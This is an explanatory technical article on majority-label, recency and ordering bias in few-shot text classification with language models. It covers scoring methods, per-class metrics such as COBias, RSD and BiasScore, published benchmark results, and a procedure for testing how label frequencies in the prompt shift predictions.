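# Majority-label, recency and ordering bias in few-shot text classification with language models

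## How a few-shot prompt classifies text and how it can favour a class

Few-shot text classification sorts texts into fixed classes using a general-purpose language model, a program trained on a large body of writing to predict how a text continues. The user writes a prompt with a handful of labelled examples, called demonstrations, adds the text to classify, and treats the model's continuation as the answer. Researchers also call this method in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. The older alternative, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights using labelled texts, often thousands of them, and produces a separate model for each task.

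A few-shot prompt is quick to write and change, but the demonstrations that show the model the task can also bias it. Their labels, and the positions of those labels, can push the model toward some classes regardless of the text being classified. The classifier then does well on the classes it favours and badly on others, though its overall accuracy may still look respectable.

### From prompt to prediction

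Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give this complete sentiment classifier with two demonstrations:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The last line of the prompt ends where a label should come. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, each standing for a class. A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At any point in a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The classifier uses only the probabilities of the two label words. Suppose the model gives "Positive" 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.60. The classifier ignores the 0.60 and divides each label word's probability by their sum, 0.40, which gives 0.75 for Positive and 0.25 for Negative. It then chooses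 Positive, the class with the higher probability.

Write *C* for the context (everything in the prompt except the new text), *x* for the new text and *w<sub>y</sub>* for the label word of class *y*. Then

$$p(y \mid x, C) = \frac{P(w_y \mid x, C)}{\sum_{y'} P(w_{y'} \mid x, C)}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\, p(y \mid x, C).$$

Dividing by the sum makes the class probabilities add up to one without changing which class scores highest. But every term depends on *C*, which can favour one class. Suppose a prompt triples the odds of "Positive" against "Negative" for every text. A review that should come out 60 to 40 for Negative now comes out 67 to 33 for Positive, while one that should come out 95 to 5 for Negative stays Negative. A constant bias therefore changes the labels of borderline texts, always towards the same class. Zhao and colleagues found such a bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of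 2020. When they replaced "Amazing." with "N/A" in the prompt above, the model scored "N/A" as 61.8% Positive.

Label words that span several tokens complicate the scoring. TREC, a question-classification benchmark, has a class called Abbreviation, and according to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhao and colleagues scored only its first token, "Ab". One can instead score the whole label by summing the log probabilities of its tokens, but each extra token adds a negative number, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. Averaging per token removes this disadvantage and can reverse the result. Suppose each token has probability 0.5 in a three-token label and 0.6 in a five-token label. The short label has the higher total probability (0.125 against 0.078) and therefore the higher sum, but the long label has the higher average.

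Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, tested both rules by sorting sentences from medical abstracts into five classes, with label words of three to five tokens. Switching from sums to averages changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points for two models with extra training (one on instructions, one on biomedical text), but lowered it by roughly 3 to 6 points for the base model. The switch also reversed which of the two further-trained models had confidence that better matched its accuracy. A comparison of two classifiers should therefore use the same scoring rule for both. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, mostly avoided the problem by using one-word label names, in lower case where possible so that the tokeniser would not split them.

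### Letting the model write its answer

The other way to get a class from a model is to let it write freely and read the result. This does not guarantee that the output is one of the labels, as *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) notes of its own set-up. The model may write "mostly positive", open with "Sure", or decline to answer, and someone has to decide how each response maps to a class.

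The two methods can disagree about the same text. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put multiple-choice questions to six instruction-tuned models and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, but on only 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Part of the disagreement came from written answers that opened with conversational phrases or refused the question. Most of the questions came without demonstrations, and a few-shot prompt that shows the answer format might well narrow the gap, so these percentages are not a reliable estimate for few-shot classification. It was also hard to extract the chosen option from the written answers. On a set of survey questions, simple string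 matching recovered the right option only 55% of the time, and Wang and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to reach 99%.

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that early base models followed instructions so poorly that their free completions were often uninterpretable. Label-word scoring became standard because it avoided this problem by ranking the permitted answers. Today, the probabilities needed for scoring are often unavailable. Lin and You (2024) point out in *COBias and Debias* that ChatGPT returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include every class. According to an error message quoted in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not provide log probabilities at all. Users of such a model can still detect a skew by counting how often it predicts each class, but they cannot use any measure or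 correction that needs the class probabilities.

### What the prompt's author chooses

A few-shot prompt involves separate choices of template, demonstrations and demonstration order. The template is the fixed wording around each text and label, including the label words and any instruction. The demonstrations are the example texts with their labels, and choosing them also determines how often each label appears.

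*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a prompt is built with two labelled demonstrations, "the greatest musicians" (1) and "redundant concept" (0). A template turns each into a line of the form "Review: … Sentiment: …", with "positive" for 1 and "negative" for 0. Joining the lines gives one of two prompts, depending on which line goes first. Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways, and eight in 40,320. Four demonstrations split evenly between two classes have only six possible label patterns, however (PPNN, PNPN, PNNP, NNPP, NPNP and NPPN, with P for positive and N for negative).

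Varying these choices one at a time makes it easier to tell which of them matter. Rasmussen and Qin found that switching between their two main prompts changed a model's mean accuracy by between 2.9 and 17.8 points. But the prompts differed in instructions, delimiters and demonstrations, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, used a cleaner design, with ten sets of demonstrations each tested in ten orders. They started each set in alphabetical order so that the same reordering could be compared across sets.

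### Four ways to favour a class

The general term is label bias, which *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) describes as a tendency to give certain answers higher probability regardless of the input. The toy prompts below all end with a review that contains no opinion, so any preference for a class must come from something other than the review.

Majority-label bias is the tendency to predict the label that is most frequent among the demonstrations. Here it would push toward Positive:

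```
Review: Funny and warm. Sentiment: Positive
Review: A joy throughout. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Superb cast. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Dull plot. Sentiment: Negative
Review: It runs two hours. Sentiment:
```

Recency bias is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. In the prompt above it would work against the majority, because the last label is Negative. With equal numbers of each label, only position is left to pull:

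```
Review: Funny and warm. Sentiment: Positive
Review: A joy throughout. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Dull plot. Sentiment: Negative
Review: Wooden acting. Sentiment: Negative
Review: It runs two hours. Sentiment:
```

Order sensitivity is broader. It covers any change in predictions or accuracy when the same demonstrations are rearranged, whatever the cause. The next prompt swaps the two positive reviews and the two negative ones, so the sequence of labels is exactly as before:

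```
Review: A joy throughout. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Funny and warm. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Wooden acting. Sentiment: Negative
Review: Dull plot. Sentiment: Negative
Review: It runs two hours. Sentiment:
```

If the model's answers change between these last two prompts, it is order-sensitive, but recency of labels cannot be the explanation.

Label-word preference is a lean toward certain label words that exists before the model sees any demonstration:

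```
Classify the review as Good or Substandard.
Review: It runs two hours. Answer:
```

"Good" is a much more common word than "Substandard", and that alone may lead the model to choose it. Zhao and colleagues call this common token bias. In their example, a model favours "United States" over "Saint Lucia" because the first appears more often in its training text.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) separates these biases by source. Majority-label and recency bias come from the context, so editing the demonstrations changes them, whereas a preference for common label words comes from the model. Fei and colleagues add that the subject matter of the texts can bias predictions.

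Real prompts tend to mix these effects. In one condition, Wang and colleagues included a single dummy example with placeholders for the question and options, and the answer "C". Measured by the first-token method, Llama2-70b-Chat then chose C about 85% of the time on survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt simply instructed it to start with a letter. The dummy example held no information about the questions, so the preference for C can hardly reflect anything the model learned about the task. But the label of a lone demonstration is both the most frequent and the most recent, so the result cannot separate majority-label bias from recency bias.

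### What a skew does to each class

Per-class accuracy, also called recall, is the share of texts truly in a class that the classifier assigns to it. It comes from a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The matrix below is from Lin and You, who prompted Llama-2-13B to classify 5,000 news items from the AG News benchmark.

| True class | Predicted World | Predicted Sports | Predicted Business | Predicted Tech | Total | Per-class accuracy |
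|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,093 | 64 | 126 | 3 | 1,286 | 85% |
| Sports | 9 | 1,247 | 14 | 0 | 1,270 | 98% |
| Business | 25 | 4 | 1,167 | 8 | 1,204 | 97% |
| Tech | 156 | 27 | 822 | 235 | 1,240 | 19% |
| Total | 1,283 | 1,342 | 2,129 | 246 | 5,000 | |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 3,742, an overall accuracy of 75%. The classifier misses four in five Tech stories, although many people would accept its overall accuracy for a four-way task with a prompt that took minutes to write.

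The Business column shows that the model predicted Business 2,129 times, although only 1,204 texts belong to that class. At least 925 of those predictions must therefore be wrong, and each is an error for the text's true class. For any classifier that gives each text exactly one class, if a class with *n* true members receives *m* predictions, and *m* is larger than *n*, the other classes together lose at least *m* − *n* texts. Here the excess limits the combined accuracy on World, Sports and Tech to at most 76%, and the actual figure is 68%. The excess doesn't determine how the errors are divided among those classes. In this case, the model wrongly labelled 962 texts as Business, and 822 of them were Tech texts.

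A lopsided matrix does not prove label bias, because some texts are ambiguous. A story about a software company's profits could reasonably go under Business, and some of the 822 may be cases of that kind. Separating label bias from ambiguity requires keeping the texts fixed and changing the prompt.

### The recurring benchmarks and models

Most of the evidence comes from a small group of public datasets:

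| Benchmark | What the model must decide | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 |
| AG News | Whether a news item is about world affairs, sports, business or technology | 4 |
| TREC | What type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a person or a location | 6 |
| DBpedia | What kind of thing an encyclopedia-style text describes, from companies to plants to albums | 14 |
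| RTE | Whether a statement follows from a passage | 2 |
| CB | Whether a statement is true, false or neither, given a passage | 3 |
| DDI | Which relation between two drugs a biomedical text expresses | 5 |

Lu and colleagues list SST-2, AG News, DBpedia and RTE as balanced (their classes are about equally common) and TREC and CB as unbalanced. Skewed predictions are easy to spot on a balanced benchmark, because each class should receive about the same number of predictions. On CB, a classifier that always predicts the most common class scores 51.8% in their evaluation.

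Zhao and colleagues named majority-label, recency and common token bias in 2021, based on experiments with GPT-3. Most measurements since then come from small and medium-sized open models. Reif and Schwartz tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. Lin and You tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Rasmussen and Qin tested models of up to 7 billion. Li and colleagues covered open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, but left out the full-size GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models because of cost. The published numbers are therefore a fair guide for someone running a 7-billion-parameter model on their own hardware, but a much weaker guide to large commercial models.

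## Measuring accuracy class by class

To find the cause of a skew, a researcher first needs to know how large it is and which classes it hurts. This requires texts with known labels, a count of right and wrong answers in each class, and a metric that summarizes the counts. The choice of metric matters because common ones can rank the same two prompts in opposite orders.

Take an invented example. A manufacturer uses a few-shot prompt to sort customer emails into Question, Complaint and Injury (someone was hurt by a product). It tries two prompts on 100 emails of each class. Prompt A gives this confusion matrix:

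| True class | Predicted Question | Predicted Complaint | Predicted Injury | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 95 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Complaint | 18 | 80 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Injury | 40 | 25 | 35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 153 | 109 | 38 | |

Prompt B gets 70 of the 100 right in every class and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels.

### Overall accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

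Write *a<sub>i</sub>* for the accuracy on class *i*, *N* for the number of classes and *π<sub>i</sub>* for the share of texts that truly belong to class *i*. Then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\, a_i, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i .$$

When the classes are the same size, the two formulas give the same result, and both prompts score 0.70. Real emails are not split so evenly, and if 80% are questions, 15% complaints and 5% injury reports, prompt A's overall accuracy rises to 0.90 while B's stays at 0.70. Questions contribute 0.76 of A's 0.90, and injury reports contribute less than 0.02.

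Balanced accuracy is 0.70 for both prompts regardless of the class mix. It gives no extra weight to the most common class, but because it is an average, it gives the same score to a prompt that misses 65% of injury reports and one that misses 30%. With only three classes, there is little reason not to list the accuracy for each.

Many papers report macro-F1 instead. The F1 score of a class combines its recall with its precision, the share of predictions of that class that are right. It equals twice the number of correct predictions of the class, divided by the sum of the number of texts predicted to be in the class and the number truly in it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), which compares models on 34 political science tasks, uses scores of this kind to show performance on rare classes.

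Because every class counts once, macro-F1 looks immune to the class mix. It isn't, since precision depends on how many texts of other classes there are to mislabel:

| | A, equal classes | B, equal classes | A, 80/15/5 mix | B, 80/15/5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

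Macro-F1 is slightly higher for B when the classes are equal in size. On the realistic mix it is much higher for A, although neither prompt's behaviour on any class has changed. B labels 15% of a very large number of questions as Injury, so only about one in five of its Injury predictions is right. That may well be a reason to reject B, but whether the prompt favours a class is a separate question.

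### What the model predicts most often

The predicted-class share is the fraction of all predictions that go to a class. For *M* texts with predictions *ŷ<sub>m</sub>*,

$$s_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_m = j\}.$$

It is the cheapest measure available, because it needs neither probabilities nor true labels. On the equal-class test, prompt A sends 51% of emails to Question, 36% to Complaint and 13% to Injury, where an unskewed classifier would send about a third to each. On the realistic mix the comparison goes wrong:

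| | Question | Complaint | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Predicted by A | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Predicted by B | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The predicted shares from the skewed prompt A almost match the true shares. Prompt B treats the classes alike, but its predicted shares are far off because more texts from the large class are mislabeled as small classes than the reverse. Someone looking for label bias should therefore compute the shares on equal numbers of texts per class, or weight the classes equally afterwards. Without labels, the predicted shares are still useful for comparing two prompts on the same texts.

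Dividing a label's predicted share by its true share can overstate how many of that label's texts the model finds, because the predicted share includes texts given the label wrongly. In the example, prompt A's ratio for Injury on the realistic mix is 0.57, but it finds only 35% of the injury reports. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, compares language models with human annotators and reports ratios of 0.25 for sarcasm and 0.20 for hateful content. It concludes that the models pick up only a quarter or a fifth of what people detect, but the ratios cannot support that, since the models may have flagged some posts that the annotators did not. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compares predicted and true rates for 20 news topics and cautions that such rates don't measure correctness on individual texts.

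If a model predicts a label far more often than it occurs, many of its predictions must be wrong. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1-70B predicted "Refutes" for over 85% of the climate claims in ClimateFEVER, although under 20% carried that label. The model therefore mislabelled more than 65% of the whole set.

### Two measures of the spread

RSD and COBias each measure how unequal the class accuracies are with a single number. Calculating either one requires labelled texts from every class, but not the model's probabilities.

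COBias, which Lin and You introduced, is the average absolute difference in accuracy over all pairs of classes:

$$\text{COBias} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} |a_i - a_j| .$$

For prompt A, the differences are 0.15 (Question and Complaint), 0.45 (Complaint and Injury) and 0.60 (Question and Injury), with an average of 0.40. For prompt B, they are all zero. Papers often report COBias in percentage points, which would make A's score 40.

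RSD, which Reif and Schwartz took over from research on fairness in classification, divides the spread by the overall accuracy *a* on the test data:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - a)^2}.$$

On equal classes, A's accuracies deviate from 0.70 by 0.25, 0.10 and −0.35. The root of the mean squared deviation is 0.255, and dividing by 0.70 gives an RSD of 0.36. B's RSD is again zero. With two equally common classes, the formula reduces to the difference between the accuracies divided by their sum, which makes published values easier to interpret. An RSD of 0.6 means that one accuracy is four times the other, such as 80% and 20%.

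Because *a* is the overall accuracy, RSD can change with the class mix even when every class accuracy stays the same. Prompt A's RSD happens to remain 0.36 on the 80/15/5 mix, but it rises to 0.80 when the mix is reversed, so that 80% of emails are injury reports and 5% are questions. COBias stays at 0.40 throughout.

COBias does not show which class is weak or which labels that class's misclassified texts received. Lin and You first compared each class with the class that receives most of its errors, and they acknowledge that accuracy differences do not always reflect that relationship. In their AG News matrix, most of the misclassified Business items were labeled World, yet World is the less accurate of the two classes. A single weak class also raises COBias less when there are many classes. If one class falls short of all the others by *d*, and the others are equal, COBias is 2*d*/*N*,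 where *N* is the number of classes. A shortfall of 65 points therefore gives a COBias of 43 with three classes but only 9 with fourteen.

Whether a gap should count for more when overall performance is low is partly a matter of taste. Lin (2026), in *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification*, argues that it should, and borrows the Gini index from research on income inequality. It follows from COBias and balanced accuracy:

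$$G = \frac{N-1}{2N \times \text{balanced accuracy}} \times \text{COBias}.$$

Two results from Llama-2 models show how much the choice of measure matters. In the AG News matrix, only Tech has low accuracy, while the class accuracies on DDI are 0, 0.87, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. AG News is more unequal than DDI by COBias (0.42 against 0.38), but much less unequal by the Gini index (0.21 against 0.67) and by RSD with equal class weights (0.44 against 1.44). The relative measures, Gini and RSD, detect a classifier that works for only one class. COBias is easier to explain to someone who wants to know how many points separate the classes. Lin treats a Gini index above 0.4 as strong imbalance, but that threshold comes from a study of how China distributes medical resources, and there is no particular reason to apply it to classifiers.

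A prompt that classifies only 10% of the examples in each class correctly still scores zero, the best possible value, on all three measures, so they are meaningful only alongside balanced accuracy.

### Measuring the probabilities

BiasScore works on the probabilities behind the predictions. Reif and Schwartz take the texts that truly belong to one class and average the probability the model gives each label. They repeat this for every class, then average the results with equal weight. If $\bar{p}(y)$ is the final average for label *y*,

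$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\bar{p}(y) - \frac{1}{N}\right|.$$

If prompt A's averages are 0.50 for Question, 0.34 for Complaint and 0.16 for Injury, when each should be a third, its BiasScore is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.17. If prompt B's averages are a third each, its BiasScore is zero. The highest possible score with *N* classes is 1 − 1/*N*, so 0.25 is half the maximum with two classes and a third of it with four.

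The measure needs class probabilities and some labelled texts, so that it can give the true classes equal weight. An earlier version by Fei and colleagues needed no labels. It compared the model's average probabilities on content-free inputs with those on random words. But the team also used the content-free inputs to correct the bias, so the comparison could not show how much bias remained after the correction.

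A model can have a small BiasScore and still classify very badly. Reif and Schwartz describe a model that gives one label an average probability of 55% and the other 45%, but ranks the same label first every time. Its BiasScore is 0.05, but on classes of equal size its accuracies are 1 and 0, and its RSD is 1. A model can also have a low RSD when its average probabilities favor one label too slightly to change its predictions on easy texts, though the same bias can change them on harder texts.

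For two classes, a simpler check on the probabilities needs no labels. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, use separation, the logarithm of the ratio between the two label words' probabilities. They compared it with the labels that five models wrote in 1,502 settings. In 92.5% of the settings where separation was above 3 or below −3, which means odds of about 20 to 1, the model gave at least 80% of its answers to one label. The same cut-off identified 84.7% of all the settings with answers that lopsided.

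Names and formulas vary between papers, so figures from different papers can be compared only after checking the definitions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) credits Reif and Schwartz for a score, but computes it from answer frequencies instead of probabilities and omits the factor of one half. With four options, its version can reach 1.5, while the original has a maximum of 0.75. The paper also puts answer frequencies into a formula that it describes as a standard deviation of recalls.

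### How many texts a rare class needs

Per-class accuracy is only as reliable as the number of test texts in the class. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(a_i) = \sqrt{\frac{a_i(1-a_i)}{n_i}},$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of texts truly in class *i*. A random sample of 400 emails pins down prompt A's overall accuracy to within about three points. But only about 20 of the 400 report an injury. If A gets 7 of those right, its accuracy on Injury is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) from 18% to 57%. Narrowing that to five points either way takes about 350 injury reports, or 7,000 emails drawn at random. It is usually cheaper to collect rare texts on purpose, measure each class separately, and restore the real mix with the weights *π<sub>i</sub>*.

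Small samples also inflate the measures of spread. Prompt B has a true COBias of zero, but chance will make its three measured accuracies differ, and COBias counts every difference as positive. In a sample of 400 emails with the realistic mix, B's expected COBias is about 0.08. A small non-zero COBias or RSD is therefore evidence of skew only if it is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. This can be checked, for instance, by simulating a classifier that is equally accurate on every class, using the same number of texts in each class as the real sample.

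BiasScore has a related problem. Reif and Schwartz compute it from 32 held-out texts per task and leave out any class that does not occur among them. If a class makes up 5% of the data, about one in five random samples of 32 texts will not contain it, and the score then does not reflect how the model handles that class.

### The survey of 279 tasks

The broadest measurement of label bias is still Reif and Schwartz's 2024 study. They tested ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B. Prompts contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations, and most results are averages over three sets of demonstrations.

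With two demonstrations or none, RSD was 0.6 or more for all the Llama-2 models and around 0.9 for the base versions, and the other model families showed similar trends. Of the 279 tasks, 197 had two classes. When two classes are equally common, an RSD of 0.9 corresponds to accuracies such as 95% and 5%, which means the model gives almost every input the same label. Eight demonstrations lowered RSD to around 0.4, and sixteen changed it little further. The smallest base model, Llama-2 7B, did worse, averaging 0.69 in a separate test with five sets of eight demonstrations.

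BiasScore also fell as demonstrations were added, from as much as 0.25 with none to about 0.05 in the best case. Instruction-tuned models had much lower RSD than their base models, but their BiasScore was often higher. Larger models also had lower RSD and higher BiasScore than smaller ones.

Reif and Schwartz explain the split between RSD and BiasScore by the model's confidence. Suppose a base model always predicts "yes", giving it an average probability of 0.55 when the answer is yes and 0.51 when it is no. Its BiasScore is 0.03 and its RSD is 1. Suppose the tuned model is nearly certain every time, and is right on 99% of the yes-texts and 70% of the no-texts. Its RSD is far better, at 0.17, but its average probability for "yes" is about 0.65, which raises its BiasScore to about 0.15. The tuned model is much more useful but still favors "yes", and this bias is more visible in its probabilities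 because they are close to 0 or 1.

The five-set test gives a practical reason not to use BiasScore in place of class accuracies. When Reif and Schwartz picked the set of demonstrations with the lowest RSD for each task, average F1 was 0.553, compared with 0.47 over all sets. Picking the set with the lowest BiasScore gave an F1 of 0.457, slightly worse than picking a set at random, and an RSD of 0.755, also worse than average. Both rules were applied with hindsight, on the test data, so the results don't show how well either would work in advance, but they do show that probabilities can be even on average while the predictions are not.

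All ten models date from 2023, so the figures are best read as a historical record, not a measure of current models. The survey is still useful because its breadth makes it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks explain the skew.

### Seven benchmarks, one model

Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, studied fewer tasks in more detail. They measured Llama-2-13B's accuracy on seven benchmarks before applying any correction. Five appeared earlier (AG News, DBpedia, TREC, RTE and DDI). The other two are SST-5, which rates film reviews on a five-step scale, and PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. In their opening example, DBpedia, the model's accuracy was 88% across all 14 classes but only 28% on the class Nature.

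That is a bad case but not a freak. Lin and You had earlier published class accuracies for the same model and benchmarks, averaged over three prompts with one random demonstration each:

| Benchmark | Overall accuracy | Weakest class | Strongest class | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 79.9% | Tech, 48.0% | Sports, 98.7% | 28.3 |
| DBpedia | 88.6% | Nature, 44.2% | Album, 99.8% | 16.2 |
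| SST-5 | 44.9% | Okay, 0.0% | Good, 81.6% | 53.1 |
| TREC | 68.5% | Entity, 9.9% | Abbreviation, 96.3% | 35.9 |
| RTE | 71.5% | False, 48.6% | True, 92.0% | 43.4 |
| DDI | 7.2% | Negative, 0.0% | Mechanism, 61.5% | 45.6 |
| PubMedQA | 55.1% | Maybe, 1.8% | No, 93.7% | 61.2 |

DBpedia has the lowest COBias of the seven datasets, even though the model gets one of its classes wrong more often than not, because its many classes dilute the effect of that one. On DDI, overall accuracy collapsed along with the weak class instead of hiding it, because about 90% of the test texts are Negative and the model almost never gave that answer. The figure for TREC's strongest class may be unreliable. An average of 96.3% over three runs fits 26 right answers out of 27, which would mean that the class has only nine test questions and each is worth 11 points per run.

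Averaged over the seven benchmarks, COBias was 40.5 with one demonstration and 39.2 with five, but it changed more on some benchmarks. It fell from 16.2 to 9.0 on DBpedia and rose from 43.4 to 61.3 on RTE, with a standard deviation of 40.4 across three prompts. With one demonstration for each class, average COBias dropped to 25.6. Overall accuracy was slightly lower than with five random demonstrations (61.9% against 63.9%), so choosing by accuracy would have favored the random demonstrations despite their higher COBias.

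The DDI runs also show why one should compute the spread for each prompt before averaging. With one demonstration, the three prompts gave these class accuracies:

| Prompt | Negative | Effect | Mechanism | Advice | Interaction | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 40.5 |
| Second | 0.0% | 91.4% | 0.3% | 17.7% | 39.6% | 44.4 |
| Third | 0.0% | 0.8% | 84.1% | 54.8% | 88.5% | 52.1 |

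The mean of the last column is the 45.6 that Lin and colleagues report. Averaging the class accuracies over prompts before taking COBias gives only 28.5, because a class that does well under one prompt can do badly under another. The 45.6 is more relevant in practice, since nobody deploys the average of three prompts. Llama-2-70B, a larger model, still had a COBias of 36.0 on this benchmark, with an overall accuracy of 8.8%.

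### Results on the models of 2026

Class-by-class results for few-shot prompts are scarce for 2026 models, and there seem to be none for the largest commercial ones. The closest is Guo and Yuan's study, which includes Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from February 2026, and the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The study used the same number of test texts for each class and eight demonstrations that alternated between the two labels. With the label words "positive" and "negative", Qwen3.5 answered "positive" 88% of the time and Llama-3 91%.

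On a two-class test with equal classes, the accuracy on each class can be calculated from two published numbers, the overall accuracy *a* and the share of positive predictions *s*. It is *a* + *s* − 0.5 on positive texts and *a* − *s* + 0.5 on negative ones. With four or more alternating demonstrations, Llama-3's overall accuracy was between 48% and 52% and about 91% of its predictions were positive, so it got roughly 91% of positive texts right and 9% of negative ones. Choosing labels at random would give a similar overall accuracy, but about 50% on each class. Guo and Yuan used a single template and a single pool of demonstrations for each pair of label words, so some of the skew may come from those prompts.

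Results were better for four-way news classification. Guo and Yuan tested the label words "world", "sports", "business" and "technology" in 15 combinations of order and number of demonstrations, with at least 12 demonstrations in each. A single label made up 70% or more of the answers in 3 of the 15 combinations for Qwen3.5, and never for Llama-3. However, 70% is a high threshold. The skewed AG News matrix from Llama-2-13B would fall well below it, because Business made up only 43% of the predictions.

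Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five models on 200 AG News items. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.907 without demonstrations and 0.635 with two. Two demonstrations can show at most two of the four labels, so the model may have favored those labels, but macro-F1 alone is not enough to confirm that. Each class had between 43 and 58 test items. An accuracy of 90% on the smallest class would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

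Class-level results for newer and larger models do exist for other set-ups. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), models sorted terrorist attacks by type without any demonstrations. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95 on bombings, level with models fine-tuned for the task, but no model without fine-tuning got above 0.09 on the class "Unknown". Label bias probably doesn't explain those low scores, since "Unknown" means whatever the human coders could not place, and the prompt gave no examples of that. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) reports a case closer to the subject, though with medical images instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B gave nearly all its answers to one or two classes, even on tasks where its probabilities ranked the cases well. In such cases the model has the information to tell the classes apart, and the skew arises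 when its probabilities are turned into a choice.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests several of the year's strongest models as agents on 750 questions about patient records. Opus 5 scored an F1 of 0.81 where the right answer was yes, 0.77 where it was no, and about 0.6 on each of two kinds of indeterminate case. GPT-5.5 had a similar profile. Strong models therefore still perform unequally across classes, though far less so than in the Llama-2 results, and the indeterminate cases here may simply be harder. Opus 5 found 63.0% of the cases in the rarer indeterminate class, and GPT-5.5 found 55.6%. Every recall reported for that class is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the class has 27 cases and that Opus 5 found two more than GPT-5.5.

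## Testing how label frequencies in the prompt shift predictions

Unequal class accuracies show that a classifier is skewed, but not why. The mix of labels among the demonstrations is the easiest possible cause to test, because the prompt writer controls it completely. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted the most frequent label in the prompt so disproportionately that they named the effect majority label bias. In later tests, an uneven mix barely changed the predictions of many open models. Differences in how many examples of the rarest label each prompt contained explain much of this apparent disagreement.

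### Running the test

A tester can measure this shift with the manufacturer's email classifier from the previous section, cut down to two classes, Question and Complaint. The tester keeps the model, the template and a test set of 100 emails per class fixed, and writes prompts with eight demonstrations, varying the number of complaints among them from zero to eight. For each of these nine mixes, the tester draws five different sets of demonstrations and shuffles each set, which gives 45 prompts and 9,000 predictions. For each prompt, the tester records the share of emails that the model labels Complaint and the accuracy on each class, then plots both against the number of complaints in the prompt.

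If the label mix has no effect, the line for the predicted share of Complaint stays level. If it is level at 65%, something else favours Complaint, perhaps the label word itself. A rising line points to majority-label bias. The accuracy plot helps distinguish this bias from the effect of confusing demonstrations. When extra complaints bias the model, accuracy rises on complaints and falls on questions, whereas confusing demonstrations are likely to lower both.

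Each mix needs five sets of demonstrations because changing the mix also changes the texts, which matter a great deal. In Reif and Schwartz's test with five sets per task, RSD had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.32. With only one set per mix, a tester could easily mistake the effect of one odd email for an effect of label frequency. More test emails would not help, since they would all share the same prompt.

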